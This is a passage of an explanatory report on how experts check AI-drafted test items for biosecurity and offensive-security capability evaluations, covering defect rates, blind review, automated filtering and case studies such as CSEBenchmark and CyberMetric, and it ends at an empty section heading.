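# Expert checking of AI-drafted test items for biosecurity and offensive-security evaluations

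## Why AI-drafted test items need scarce experts to check them

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system could help someone do serious harm, most often with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers run them before releasing a model, as do independent evaluators such as SecureBio, which focuses on biology. The results can change how a company releases a model. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because, after better evaluation results, it could no longer rule out that its best models would help people with a basic science background develop weapons of mass destruction.

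Each test is made up of items. An item is either a question with an answer key (the answer or grading rule used to score responses) or a task with the environment in which the model works and the grader that scores it. A language model can now write a full first draft of an item for cents, and these drafts pile up faster than anyone can check whether they are correct. Checking them takes a domain expert, someone with research or professional training in the hazardous field itself, such as virology or exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

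### Questions and tasks

Biosecurity tests mostly use questions. SecureBio uses multiple-response questions, where the model must select every correct answer, and open questions, which a grader scores against a rubric. ProtocolQA, a public set of 82 questions, is a good example of the style. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that these questions were written by altering or removing a step in a published laboratory protocol and asking which change would fix the procedure. A harmless item of this sort might describe a failed attempt at routine PCR, the reaction laboratories use to copy DNA. The protocol omits the copying enzyme, and the answer key reads "add the polymerase".

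Offensive-security tests mostly use tasks that run on a computer. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the evaluator hides a string of text, the flag, on a practice machine, and the model has to break in and read it. An easy challenge might be a toy web shop with a weak administrator password and the flag on the administrator's page. A short program grades the attempt by comparing the string the model submits with the real flag. Meta used Cybench, a public collection of 40 such challenges from past competitions, and gave each model ten fifteen-minute attempts at every challenge.

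The two fields don't divide neatly into questions and tasks. Some multiple-choice questions cover hacking, and *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored biological design tasks against existing laboratory measurements. But questions and tasks fail in different ways. Someone can run a hacking task to see whether the intended solution yields the flag. A question about why a cell culture died can't be checked that way, so its answer key is only as good as the knowledge of whoever wrote or approved it.

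### Why developers have models write the drafts

Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them, and this now happens within a year or two. On Cybench, the open models in Meta's comparison solved between 7 and 11 of the 40 challenges. By then, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 40, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, which covered Anthropic's announcement of the model in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, even at the lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspected that some of these old vulnerabilities were in the model's training data, so it built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. The second version will have the same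 problem once a later model trains on more recent data.

The same thing has happened in biology. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory experiments with viruses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists who answered questions within their own areas. Anthropic found that Claude went from below the expert baseline on this test to well above it within a year. By the summer of 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* stated that OpenAI's model had outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, with about 54% on the virology test. That score leaves room for improvement, so the test can still rank models, but it can no longer show whether a model has caught up with specialists,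 which was much of its purpose.

In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) called many biology tests "pretty much saturated". Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how much each question reveals about the test-taker. They found that many tasks had stopped being informative, but a group of difficult ones still separated strong models from weaker ones. Evaluators therefore need more hard items in particular, which are the most expensive to write by hand.

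Staffing figures show how much expert labor these test items require. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), 14 subject-matter experts wrote and peer-reviewed 107 items, fewer than eight per person. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) required six senior security experts, each with more than five years' experience; one part of it contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications. *BountyBench* (2025) shows what takes time in security. Its builders started from reports of real vulnerabilities, reproduced each one, and wrote an executable exploit for it. They confirmed that the exploit worked in the environment the model would see, added checks that the surrounding software still functioned, and ran those checks repeatedly to remove any that failed at random. They also reviewed one another's code at every step.

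Models can take over much of this drafting. In *EvoProbe* (2026), AI agents received 17 Cybench challenges with reference solutions as examples and wrote new security tasks, each with four to six scored subtasks. For DRYLAB-Bench, two computational biologists led the scenario design and used language models as assistants. The team kept only scenarios for which good measurements already existed. Although the models reduced the drafting work, a third, independent biologist then had to review every candidate. Thirty scenarios remained after this review.

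### Why a fluent draft may be wrong

Language models learn to imitate human writing, and the form of an exam question is easy to imitate. A drafted item can have a realistic laboratory scenario, tempting wrong options and a confident explanation of the key even when the biology is false. In the PCR example, a model might add an option about lowering the temperature at which the DNA primers attach. If the temperature in the protocol is too high, the protocol has a second fault, and a key that lists only the enzyme is incomplete in a way that a reader without bench experience would not notice.

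Tasks can be flawed too. The flag may sit in a file that anyone can open, so a model can pass without attacking anything. The EvoProbe prompt discouraged exposed answers and single-command shortcuts, but an instruction to avoid a fault is not evidence that the draft avoids it. People also make such mistakes. OpenAI dropped an in-house test of research ability partly because some problems turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions, which made the results hard to interpret.

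Virologists should still check the test items that models write, even though models now outscore them on virology questions. One reason is that a model that scores 54% gets nearly half the questions wrong, and it can write the same mistakes into an answer key. Asking the same model to answer its own question won't reliably expose the error, because the misunderstanding that shaped the key is likely to shape the answer too. A test keyed this way would partly measure how often models give the same answers.

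Experts are also needed to check relevance, because it takes someone who knows the work to judge whether an item touches a step where an attacker would really get stuck. Chan and colleagues caution that a benchmark score does not establish that a model can carry out an experiment from start to finish. SecureBio's scientists questioned GPT-5.6 Sol at length and found it concise and technically refined, but still in need of human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

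The experts' score of 22.1% is also a reason for some caution about expert review. Reviewers may have more time and literature available than test-takers, but a specialist who gets most questions in their own area wrong will not catch every incorrect answer key.

### Why so few people can check

Expertise in these fields is narrow. SecureBio says its World-Class Bio test covers knowledge "held by only a handful of specialists in the world". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the test has 70 questions. Some of them may have fewer competent reviewers than a review committee would ideally have. Security is also split into specialties. Cybench alone covers cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics and the exploitation of compiled programs, and an expert in one of these may be only moderately informed about another.

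Much of the knowledge is also unwritten. Anthropic's examples are the subtle visual cues that a reaction is ready and the protocol steps that laboratories pass on by word of mouth. A non-specialist with a search engine cannot check an answer key that depends on such things. The extent of this tacit knowledge is disputed. In a 2024 Anthropic pilot, all eight participants did surprisingly well at real laboratory tasks, including those who had only the internet to help them. But the protocols were basic, and test writers now want highly advanced items. In security, the equivalent is experience of making exploits work. BountyBench reports that even after someone has replicated a published vulnerability, turning it into a reliable executable takes further work.

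Reviewers must also be people a developer can trust with the material. An item about growing or spreading a pathogen may teach a malicious reader how to do it, and an accurate draft is more dangerous than a flawed one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company designed its long biological-risk questions with Gryphon Scientific because of that firm's experience with dangerous agents in a national-security setting. Meta's experts wrote questions about proxy organisms, which resemble the dangerous ones but can do less harm, and the company still kept the question sets private. In security, AgentCyberRange includes 18 zero-days, flaws for which no fix existed when its builders found them, and anyone who reviews such a task learns how to attack software that people are using.

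For ordinary subjects, a test maker can post draft items on a crowdwork site and let many people vote on them. Doing this with biosecurity or offensive-security items would spread hazardous information and let answers leak into future models' training data. But keeping items secret also prevents outsiders from correcting faulty ones for free. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that outsiders know very little about the quality of most biorisk tests beyond the public benchmarks, perhaps because developers withhold details for safety.

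The people who pass all these filters have other demands on their time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had experts judge attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Technical experts usually qualified through an advanced or finished doctorate in the relevant field or through specific weapons expertise, and each plan took four to six separate expert evaluations. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of one of Anthropic's release decisions, estimates that the human assessments behind the decision may have involved fewer than ten experts, with three for chemical weapons. If a major release decision relies on so few experts, it will be hard to get them to check a backlog of drafted test questions.

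### Counting good and bad items

A defect is any fault that makes an item unfit for use: a wrong answer key, two correct answers where the key allows one, missing context, or irrelevance to the threat. The defect rate is the share of items in a set that have at least one defect.

Suppose that a model drafts 2,000 items and that 300 of them, or 15%, are defective, though nobody knows which. The 15% is an assumption, and the actual rate could be very different. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) reports an audit of 71 security tests that its own system had written, and one was unsound, a rate of 1.4%. At that rate, 2,000 drafts would contain about 28 defective items. But the audit is weak evidence about drafted questions on bench virology, because the tests were programs that the team could run against sample code, they covered 28 scenarios from an existing benchmark, and the auditors were judging their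 own system.

Reviewers can go wrong in two directions. A false accept is a bad item that they keep, and a false reject is a good item that they throw away. Reviewer sensitivity is the probability that a reviewer catches a defect that is there. If reviewers read all 2,000 drafts with a sensitivity of 80%, and wrongly discard 5% of the sound ones, the result looks like this (both percentages are only for illustration):

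| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 60 (false accepts) | 240 | 300 |
| Sound | 1,615 | 85 (false rejects) | 1,700 |
| Total | 1,675 | 325 | 2,000 |

The yield, the share of drafts that reviewers accept, is 1,675 out of 2,000, or about 84%. The residual defect rate, the share of defective items left once checking is finished, is 60 out of 1,675, or 3.6%. In general, with a defect rate *d*, a sensitivity *s* and a share *f* of sound items wrongly rejected:

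yield = *d*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)

residual defect rate = *d*(1 − *s*) ÷ yield

The residual rate in the second formula depends mostly on sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% halves the false accepts and lowers the residual rate to 1.8%. Doubling the false rejects raises the rate only from 3.6% to 3.8%, but it discards another 85 usable items. If reviewers tend to reject what they find hard, those may be the items the test needed most.

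False accepts distort scores. If all 300 defective items had wrong keys and stayed in the set, a model that knew every answer would score 85%, and a developer might conclude that the model still had gaps in its knowledge. Tasks with a shortcut raise scores and make a model look more dangerous than it is.

If 14 experts, the number who wrote BioSecBench-Refusal, divided the 2,000 drafts equally, each would have about 143 to judge. Machine drafting saves them work only if judging the drafts takes less effort than writing the surviving items themselves. Otherwise, reviewing replaces writing as the bottleneck. If the experts get through only a few hundred drafts before the model is due for release, the developer has to decide what it can claim about a test set when no expert has read most of the items.

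## What a reviewer must establish about each item

When an expert approves a draft, they vouch for several things at once. A question may have the right answer and still be useless, because nobody planning an attack would need to know it. In working order, the reviewer has to settle six questions:

1. Is the item well posed?
2. Is the answer key correct, and is it the only correct answer?
3. Are the wrong options plausible?
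4. Does the item test something that the threat model needs?
5. Is it hard for the intended reason?
6. Is the item itself too sensitive to store or share?

A threat model is an account of who might do harm, by what route, and what they would need from an AI system to succeed. The order of the checks is mostly meant to save work, because a reviewer who finds that a question has no definite answer can skip the remaining checks. A team with few specialists might check relevance sooner, since people can often tell that an item is irrelevant without solving it.

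### The question, the key and the wrong options

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, and gave working definitions for the first two checks. A problem is valid if it doesn't contradict itself and gives enough information for a definite solution, with every assumption either stated or standard in the field. An answer is valid if it is correct for the problem as written, including its units and format, and allows for equivalent answers.

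By keeping these apart, the reviewer can see what to repair. Suppose the protocol in the PCR question about the missing enzyme also omits the temperature for the step where the primers attach. The key is still true, but a biologist could reasonably suspect the missing temperature instead. The reviewer can fix this by adding the temperature to the protocol, but not by changing the key.

Showing that a key is the only correct answer takes more work than showing that it is correct, because the reviewer must also find a reason to reject every other option. In a multiple-response question, each option is a separate claim, and one misjudged claim makes the whole key wrong. The rubric for an open question has to accept good answers that its writer didn't think of. The grader for a hacking task has to accept every real solution and reject shortcuts.

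The answer options can also give the answer away. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, applies 19 rules from education. One forbids a correct option that repeats words from the question. The PCR item breaks this rule if it spells out "polymerase chain reaction", because a test-taker can then pick "add the polymerase" without knowing what a polymerase does. Another rule forbids a correct option that combines elements repeated across the wrong options.

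*SciCustom* (2026) describes a test for such cues on model-written science questions. When a model saw only the options and a simplified question, without the scientific context, its accuracy fell to 22%, close to chance. That is good evidence that the options contained few cues, but it doesn't establish that the options marked wrong were actually false. A wrong option may tempt an expert because it is defensible, so anyone who makes the wrong options more tempting has to check again that they are false.

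### A complete check of 11,468 questions

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, did all of this for CSEBenchmark, a large machine-drafted test. They took 345 topics from public study guides for security professionals and collected a source text for each. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, listed the subjects each passage covered and wrote five questions per subject, each with a key and three wrong options. It drafted 11,743 questions for $234.50, about two cents each. Software then removed near-duplicates, leaving 11,468.

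Annotators with cybersecurity expertise answered every one of these without the source text. Whenever an annotator's answer differed from the key, a senior expert reviewed the question. The review took 672 hours and the corrections another 100. The team found 1,726 defective questions, or 15%:

| Defect | Questions | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer in the key | 384 | Replaced the answer |
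| More than one correct option | 298 | Had a model write new wrong options |
| No correct option | 149 | Supplied a correct answer |
| Missing context | 261 | Added the context |
| Wrong options too easy to dismiss | 216 | Had a model write new wrong options |
| Weak relevance to the topic | 397 | Removed the question |
| Duplicate of another question | 14 | Removed the question |
| Wrong type of question for the topic | 7 | Removed the question |
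| Total | 1,726 | Repaired 1,308, removed 418 |

The first three rows concern the answer key and together account for 831 questions, or 7.2% of those reviewed. If the team had used the drafts unchanged, some answers to these questions would have been graded wrongly. After the 418 removals, 11,050 questions remained.

The repairs are the weakest part of the procedure. A language model wrote new wrong options for 514 questions, and the team reports no second review of the repaired items. If the new options were mistakenly correct as often as those in the original drafts, about 13 of these questions would again have more than one right answer. That is a small number in a set of this size, but such errors would affect scores more in a short test of hazardous knowledge.

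The senior expert also saw only the mismatches, so a mistake that the annotator shared with the key could get through. One published question asks which additional measure would make a system with local authentication, where the machine itself checks the user's password, more secure. The key is SSL, which encrypts network traffic, and one of the options marked wrong is centralized user management. Models often changed their answer when the options changed order, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models didn't understand the topic well. But the question may be at fault, because an administrator could defend central management, and SSL helps only if people log in over a network, which the question doesn't mention.

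The 15% was measured on an easier job than checking tests of dangerous capabilities, and the hours are likely to be an underestimate for hazardous material. Most of CSEBenchmark is general knowledge. Only 3,759 of the final questions, about a third, belong to its section on security skills, while programming and web technology make up 43%. The questions come from textbooks, reputable websites and official documentation, and GPT-4o, the best model in the 2025 comparison, answered 85% of them correctly under strict scoring. A reviewer could check a question in about three and a half minutes on average. Frontier items on virology or exploit development are much harder to solve, and a model drafting at the edge of its knowledge will probably make more mistakes, although current models write better drafts than GPT-4-Turbo did.

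### Answering before seeing the key

CSEBenchmark's annotators used blind answering, in which the reviewer answers the item before seeing the drafted key. Reading the key and its explanation first and judging whether they are correct is quicker, but a plausible key can sway the reviewer. For example, if an item asks for the fault in a protocol and the key is "add the polymerase", a biologist who has read the key confirms that the enzyme is missing and moves on. Without the key, the biologist has to go through the whole protocol and is more likely to notice that the temperature is wrong too.

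Withholding the source text from reviewers can also help catch errors in the source itself. *SALUTE* (2026), a benchmark for the defence domain, used a model as judge to score each question from 1 to 5. It instructed the model to check whether the source supported the key and not to use outside knowledge. This check can expose a key that the drafting model invented, but if the source is out of date, a question that repeats its error can still get full marks. CSEBenchmark's annotators had only their own knowledge to rely on, so they could have noticed such an error.

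An expert rubric in *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (2026) also depends on a source text. The reviewer decides whether someone who has understood the text would find the key clearly correct and the other options clearly incorrect. That standard suits a reading test, but a reviewer can't apply it to an item about the unwritten skills of a virology laboratory, because there is no source text.

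Blind answering takes longer, and it stops working when the reviewer can't solve the item. Reviewers who only matched the virologists' 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test would disagree with the key on 78 of 100 questions even if every key were correct, and a more senior expert would have to check all 78. Reviewers would probably do better than that in practice, but on the hardest items a mismatch may still be more likely to come from the reviewer's mistake than from a wrong key. For those items, it makes sense to show the reviewer the key after an honest attempt and ask whether it changes their mind, because some answers are hard to find but easy to confirm.

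Zhai and colleagues had experts review the question, the given answer and the worked solution, while several models each made eight independent attempts at the problem. The team treated extreme disagreement between the models' answers and the key as a warning. After a round of repairs, 689 of the 2,500 questions (28%) were still undecided. The team kept these as a separate group and tagged each with the expertise needed to resolve it. Reviewers have to guess in such cases if the review form offers only "accept" and "reject".

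There is also a compromise between working blind and seeing everything. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes AgentSLR, a system in which language models find research articles on dangerous diseases and extract data from them. Six epidemiologists, whom the team assigned according to their expertise, each agreed to spend up to ten hours checking its output. Their form had a fixed order:

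1. Record the article and the pathogen.
2. Note any serious problems in the converted text of the article.
3. Before looking at the extracted data, decide whether the article contains anything relevant.
4. Rate the relevance of the system's extraction.
5. Mark each extracted field as accurate or not.
6. Grade the system's overall competence from 1 to 7.
7. Estimate the time the review took.

Only the third step was blind. It added little work, since the experts had to read the article anyway, and it made them commit to a judgement before the system's answer could influence them. They were then quite strict about relevance, agreeing that the system had found relevant data in 66% of cases for epidemiological parameters, 61% for outbreaks and only 40% for models of how a disease spreads. They were more generous about the individual fields, which they checked with the output in view, and judged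 77% to 83% of them accurate.

One comparison suggests that seeing the system's output may have influenced the experts' judgments. They accepted 81% of its numerical values for epidemiological parameters. When software compared the system's values with those that other epidemiologists had extracted for published reviews, only 14% to 23% matched, depending on the disease. Much of this gap may come from the software comparison, which counted the same number in a different format as an error and may have paired different estimates from the same article. But some experts may also have accepted a value because it was already in front of them. The study had no group that extracted the values without seeing the system's output, so it can't separate these explanations.

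A similar form for test items could ask the reviewer to write down an answer, or at least what the answer depends on, before showing the answer key.

### Relevance to the threat

A reviewer can solve an item correctly without learning whether it belongs in the test. Weak relevance was the most common defect in CSEBenchmark, with 397 cases. The standard there was only that a question fit its topic in a study guide, and a dangerous-capability test has to meet a stricter one.

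*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, requires a developer to name the type of actor, the route of misuse and the AI capability of concern. Its example is a small group with no more than an undergraduate science education and modest funds, for whom specialized laboratory technique is a major barrier. Under this threat model, a question about rescuing a failed experiment is relevant, but one about who discovered a virus is not, even if few people know the answer.

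*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends matching tasks to individual steps on the path to harm, so that the results together indicate how far a model could take someone. It also recommends that threat models draw on past attempts at bioterrorism as well as on what new technology makes possible. A reviewer who applies this advice needs to know where attackers have failed, which even an excellent bench virologist may never have had a reason to study. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the questions that OpenAI designed with the national-security specialists at Gryphon Scientific covered all the main stages of creating a biological threat.

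Some teams build this separation into their procedure. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, experts reviewed one another's items for both technical accuracy and suitability for inclusion. Each item about routine research cites a published work in which the task would have been relevant, so a second reviewer can check the source.

DRYLAB-Bench, by Wang, Li and colleagues, derives eight categories of biosecurity risk from international regulatory frameworks. This makes relevance easier to trace than if it rested on one person's opinion. But every scenario also needed existing measurements, so the test favours what biologists have already measured and can exclude highly relevant scenarios because there is no data to grade them.

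### Hard for the intended reason

When every model fails an item, the models may lack the knowledge it tests or the answer key may be wrong, and the scores look the same in both cases.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that models missed questions for several reasons. The study tested models on 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams, then checked those that at most one model had answered correctly against the original exam materials. Two had wrong answer keys. Others depended on an image or referred to another question that the models couldn't see, and some were just difficult.

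Zhai and colleagues found a much larger effect in Humanity's Last Exam. The models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on items whose question or answer had been wrong and was then repaired. The experts making the repairs could consult model-written proposals, so some new keys may have shifted towards the answers models tend to give. But the experts made the final decisions, and it would take a large shift to explain a rise of that size. Much of the apparent difficulty of these items probably came from errors in the questions and answers.

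Faulty keys matter especially to developers who want hard items, because selecting items that models fail also selects items with faulty keys. If 1,000 unreviewed drafts had faulty keys at CSEBenchmark's rate of 7.2%, 72 would be faulty. A model that answers 80% of the other 928 correctly would miss 186 of them. If it never matched a faulty key, it would miss 258 items in all, 28% of them faulty. That share rises as models improve, reaching 61% for a model that answers 95% of the sound items correctly.

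A reviewer needs to be able to say why the item is hard. For example, another specialist can confirm that an item depends on a visual cue that protocols leave out. If the only evidence of difficulty is a low score, the reviewer needs to recheck the answer key.

### Whether the item is safe to keep

Finally, the reviewer must check how much hazardous information the item itself contains. Liu and colleagues want tests to measure capabilities that could help an attacker while including as little hazardous information as possible. These aims often conflict, because an accurate item can teach an attacker something.

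The person who solved the item may not be the best judge of this, because specialists can easily underestimate how much a routine trick would help a beginner. Whoever decides needs to know what is already public, what attackers have lacked, and how securely the developer can store the material. For security items, they also need to know whether the affected software has a fix and how many people still run the old version.

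This check comes last on the list, but someone should do a quick version before the draft goes to any reviewers, because each reviewer adds to the number of people who have read it. The full decision has to wait until the corrections are finished, because a corrected answer key may be more dangerous than the faulty one. The team can then keep the item under restricted access, rewrite it around a harmless substitute, or delete it.

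A team may also be able to publish part of an item. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how readily models disclose hazardous biomedical information, has a release policy that restricts access to some material and makes the rest public, including the scoring rubric, analysis code, overall results and sanitized descriptions of its 24 core scenarios. The sanitized descriptions use abstract placeholders in place of restricted entities, operational parameters and procedural details. Other researchers can see how the test works, but they can't check an answer key whose essential details are missing.

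McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer could give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in its own report on the model. They also ask for at least one example item per test, which can be heavily redacted as long as readers can still see how complex the task is.

Outsiders can't judge a test's relevance or difficulty without an example question. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) discusses a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge described in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions covered simple facts or something closer to real assistance. One redacted example would have given them a much better idea, and the other 32 questions could have stayed private.

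## Filtering drafts before an expert sees them

Triage determines which drafts an expert reads. Software does most of it, helped by people who aren't domain experts. A filter can delete a draft, send it back for rewriting or flag it for an expert. Flagging is safest when a filter is unreliable, because the expert can rescue a good item that would otherwise be deleted unseen. But every flag takes expert time, so developers first run the filters that delete drafts or send them back, and reserve flags for drafts whose answer key may be wrong.

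### Format, duplicates and missing context

The simplest filter is a short program that checks an item's form, for example whether a question has four options and whether the key names one of them. *XDomainBench* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning across several fields, built such checks into its drafting process. Each item needed a self-contained prompt, a fixed output format and a reference answer or rubric, and the drafting software could retry a limited number of times when an item failed. Format checks reliably catch malformed items, but they can't detect a false answer in the right format.

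The next step is to remove duplicates, because a model that drafts thousands of items will repeat some of them. Duplicates waste reviewers' time and give one piece of knowledge extra weight in the score. Exact copies are easy to find. To find reworded copies, software converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the embeddings are. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behavior in AI systems, a program went through user queries in a fixed order and dropped any whose similarity to an earlier one was 0.85 or higher, which left 368. A manual review then removed about one in eight of these, which were remaining near-duplicates or non-English entries, and left 322.

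The program can also delete too much. A PCR protocol without the copying enzyme and the same protocol without the primers are almost identical as text, but the two questions have different answer keys. Because this method keeps whichever version came first, it may also discard the better one.

Another easy filter checks for missing context. A model drafting from a source text often refers to it with phrases like "according to Figure 1", but the test-taker can't see the figure. Searching for such phrases finds the obvious cases, and a language model finds more. Neither is likely to detect missing information that the question doesn't refer to, such as the temperature left out of the PCR protocol.

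### Asking other models

Software can check an item's key by having several models answer the question without seeing the key, then flagging the item if most of their answers differ from it. This catches slips, such as a key that reads B when the explanation supports C, and factual errors that only the drafting model makes. It misses errors that the models share, and on a hard test it flags many good items. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so its answers would differ from 46% of the keys even if every key were correct.

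*SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for generating safety, security and privacy tests, selects items using answers from a panel of models. An item's difficulty is the share of models that fail it. Its separability, which measures how well it distinguishes between models, is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share that succeed. Separability peaks at 0.25 when half the models succeed and is zero when all succeed or all fail.

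If all eight models on a panel know the right answer but the key is wrong, the item gets the highest possible difficulty and a separability of zero. A developer who requires both properties will drop it, along with every sound item that is too hard for all eight models. But if four of the eight share the mistake in the key, separability is 0.25 and the faulty item looks ideal.

A model can also judge whether an item is sound by reading the question and key together. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, tried this with OpenAI's o1 model on the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model was given each question, its key and some answers from other models. It had to name the type of fault and briefly justify its verdict, so that a human expert only needed to check the reasoning. Its "invalid" verdicts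 were correct 98% of the time.

That result provides little evidence about wrong keys, because only about one of the 100 questions had one. About 30 questions were invalid, and roughly 28 of those had a grading fault, such as a program that accepts "$7" but marks "$7.00" wrong. About one was ambiguous. Truong and colleagues expect a judge to find wrong keys and ambiguous wording effectively on a saturated test, but new virology items are supposed to be harder than the items on such a test. For security tasks, a judge can read the environment and the grader, but running the task usually gives better evidence.

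### How CyberMetric filtered 11,000 drafts

*CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024) combined most of these filters and reported what each stage removed, though the models used are now very old. The researchers split over 100,000 pages of security standards, books and research papers into long passages, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo wrote ten multiple-choice questions from each.

| Stage | Who or what did the work | Questions left |
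|---|---|---|
| Drafting | GPT-3.5-turbo | 11,000 |
| Grammar, meaning and relevance to security | Falcon-180B, a language model, removed 1.7%; people removed another 2.3% in over 30 hours | 10,560 |
| Better English and missing context | A grammar model found 230 questions to improve; Falcon-180B looked for questions that depended on unseen material | 10,470 |
| Answer keys, then redundant questions | GPT-4, GPT-4o and a Mixtral model flagged doubtful keys; experts read every flagged question, and the stage took over 200 hours | 10,000 |

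The three models in the last stage saw the answer key rather than answering blind. Experts who read the flagged questions found many inaccurate or imprecise. Some had more than one correct answer. Some still referred to "chapter 4" or "the author's opinion", although Falcon-180B had already looked for such references. Some keys were out of date, including one that named Apache as the most common web server, which had been true in 2015. Specialists also confirmed that some of the reputable sources were wrong.

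In describing this stage, Tihanyi and colleagues don't say how many questions were flagged. At CSEBenchmark's average of three and a half minutes per question, 200 hours would cover about 3,400, a third of the set. Flagged questions probably take longer than average, so experts likely never checked the answer keys for most of the 10,000. The paper's table of topics nevertheless marks every group of questions as verified. Experts fully validated only two subsets, one of 80 questions and one of 500.

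Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that 2–3% of the 10,000 questions still have faults, which would be 200 to 300 questions. The estimate comes right after a comparison of scores, with no mention of a random check of the unflagged questions, which would have been much better evidence. Their reasoning is that if the large set contained many wrong keys, models would do much worse on it than on the validated subsets. They give 30% as an example of a worrying difference, and none of the leading models came close to that:

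| Model | 500 validated questions | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 87.3% | 80.3% |
| Falcon-180B | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 85.1% | 87.5% |

This comparison can rule out a very high rate of wrong keys, but it can't distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 5%. If the two sets were equally hard and GPT-4o never matched a wrong key, its drop of 4.5 points would mean 4.8% of the keys in the large set were wrong. But Tihanyi and colleagues point out that the large set has proportionally more questions about recent guidelines unfamiliar to many models, which could explain the drop without any wrong keys. The same model's score could also vary by three or four points between runs. A drop of 30 points would require about a third of the keys to be wrong.

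The filtering also affects the comparison, because GPT-4o was one of the three models that screened the keys. If all three accepted a wrong key, the question stayed in the set, and GPT-4o probably got a point for it later. Its score is therefore a poor way to detect these errors.

### Flags from patterns of right and wrong answers

Statistical flags don't require anyone to read the question. They use only a table of which models answered which questions correctly. Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of reporting a model's mean score, and assume that this score contains everything the test can reveal about the model's ability. It follows that the test measures a single ability, and that the chance of a correct answer has the form

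P(model *i* answers question *j* correctly) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Psychologists call this the Rasch model. Under this model, greater ability raises the chance of success on every question, so models that get one question right should also tend to do well on the others. When the opposite happens, the question is suspicious. For example, if a key is wrong, strong models lose the point because they know the right answer, while some weak models get it by guessing.

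Truong and colleagues measure this in three ways:

- The average tetrachoric correlation between a question and all the others. This type of correlation treats each right or wrong answer as the visible result of an underlying continuous trait.
- The scalability coefficient, which compares how strongly the question varies together with the others against what chance would produce.
- The item-total correlation, between success on the question and the total score.

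None of these should be negative if the assumption holds. The team applied the first to nine benchmarks on subjects such as math, medicine and AI safety, and reviewers read the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the best case, reviewers found a real flaw in 42 of the 50, a precision of 84%.

Precision is the share of flagged questions that are faulty, so it doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed. If faults were as common across all 997 GSM8K questions as in the 100 that the o1 judge examined, about 300 questions would be faulty. Even if all 50 flagged questions were faulty, the method would have found only a sixth of that total. Truong and colleagues also tested the three statistics against 88 GSM8K questions that earlier reviewers had labeled invalid. Each statistic missed some of them, and they didn't all flag the same questions.

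The method needs many models because each model adds only one right or wrong answer per question. With five models, a negative correlation could easily arise by chance. On GSM8K, precision rose and became more stable as the team added models, and it also improved when the models came from more organizations. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

That is a serious obstacle for hazardous items. A developer would have to either send them to many other companies or run dozens of downloadable models on its own machines, and the second option leaves out its competitors' best systems. The statistics also fail on the hardest items, because if every model gets a question wrong, the results don't vary and can't be correlated with those on other questions. A sound question can also correlate negatively with the rest if it tests a different skill. This could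 easily happen in a test that mixes laboratory troubleshooting with planning, because a model may be good at one and bad at the other.

### Filtering for relevance

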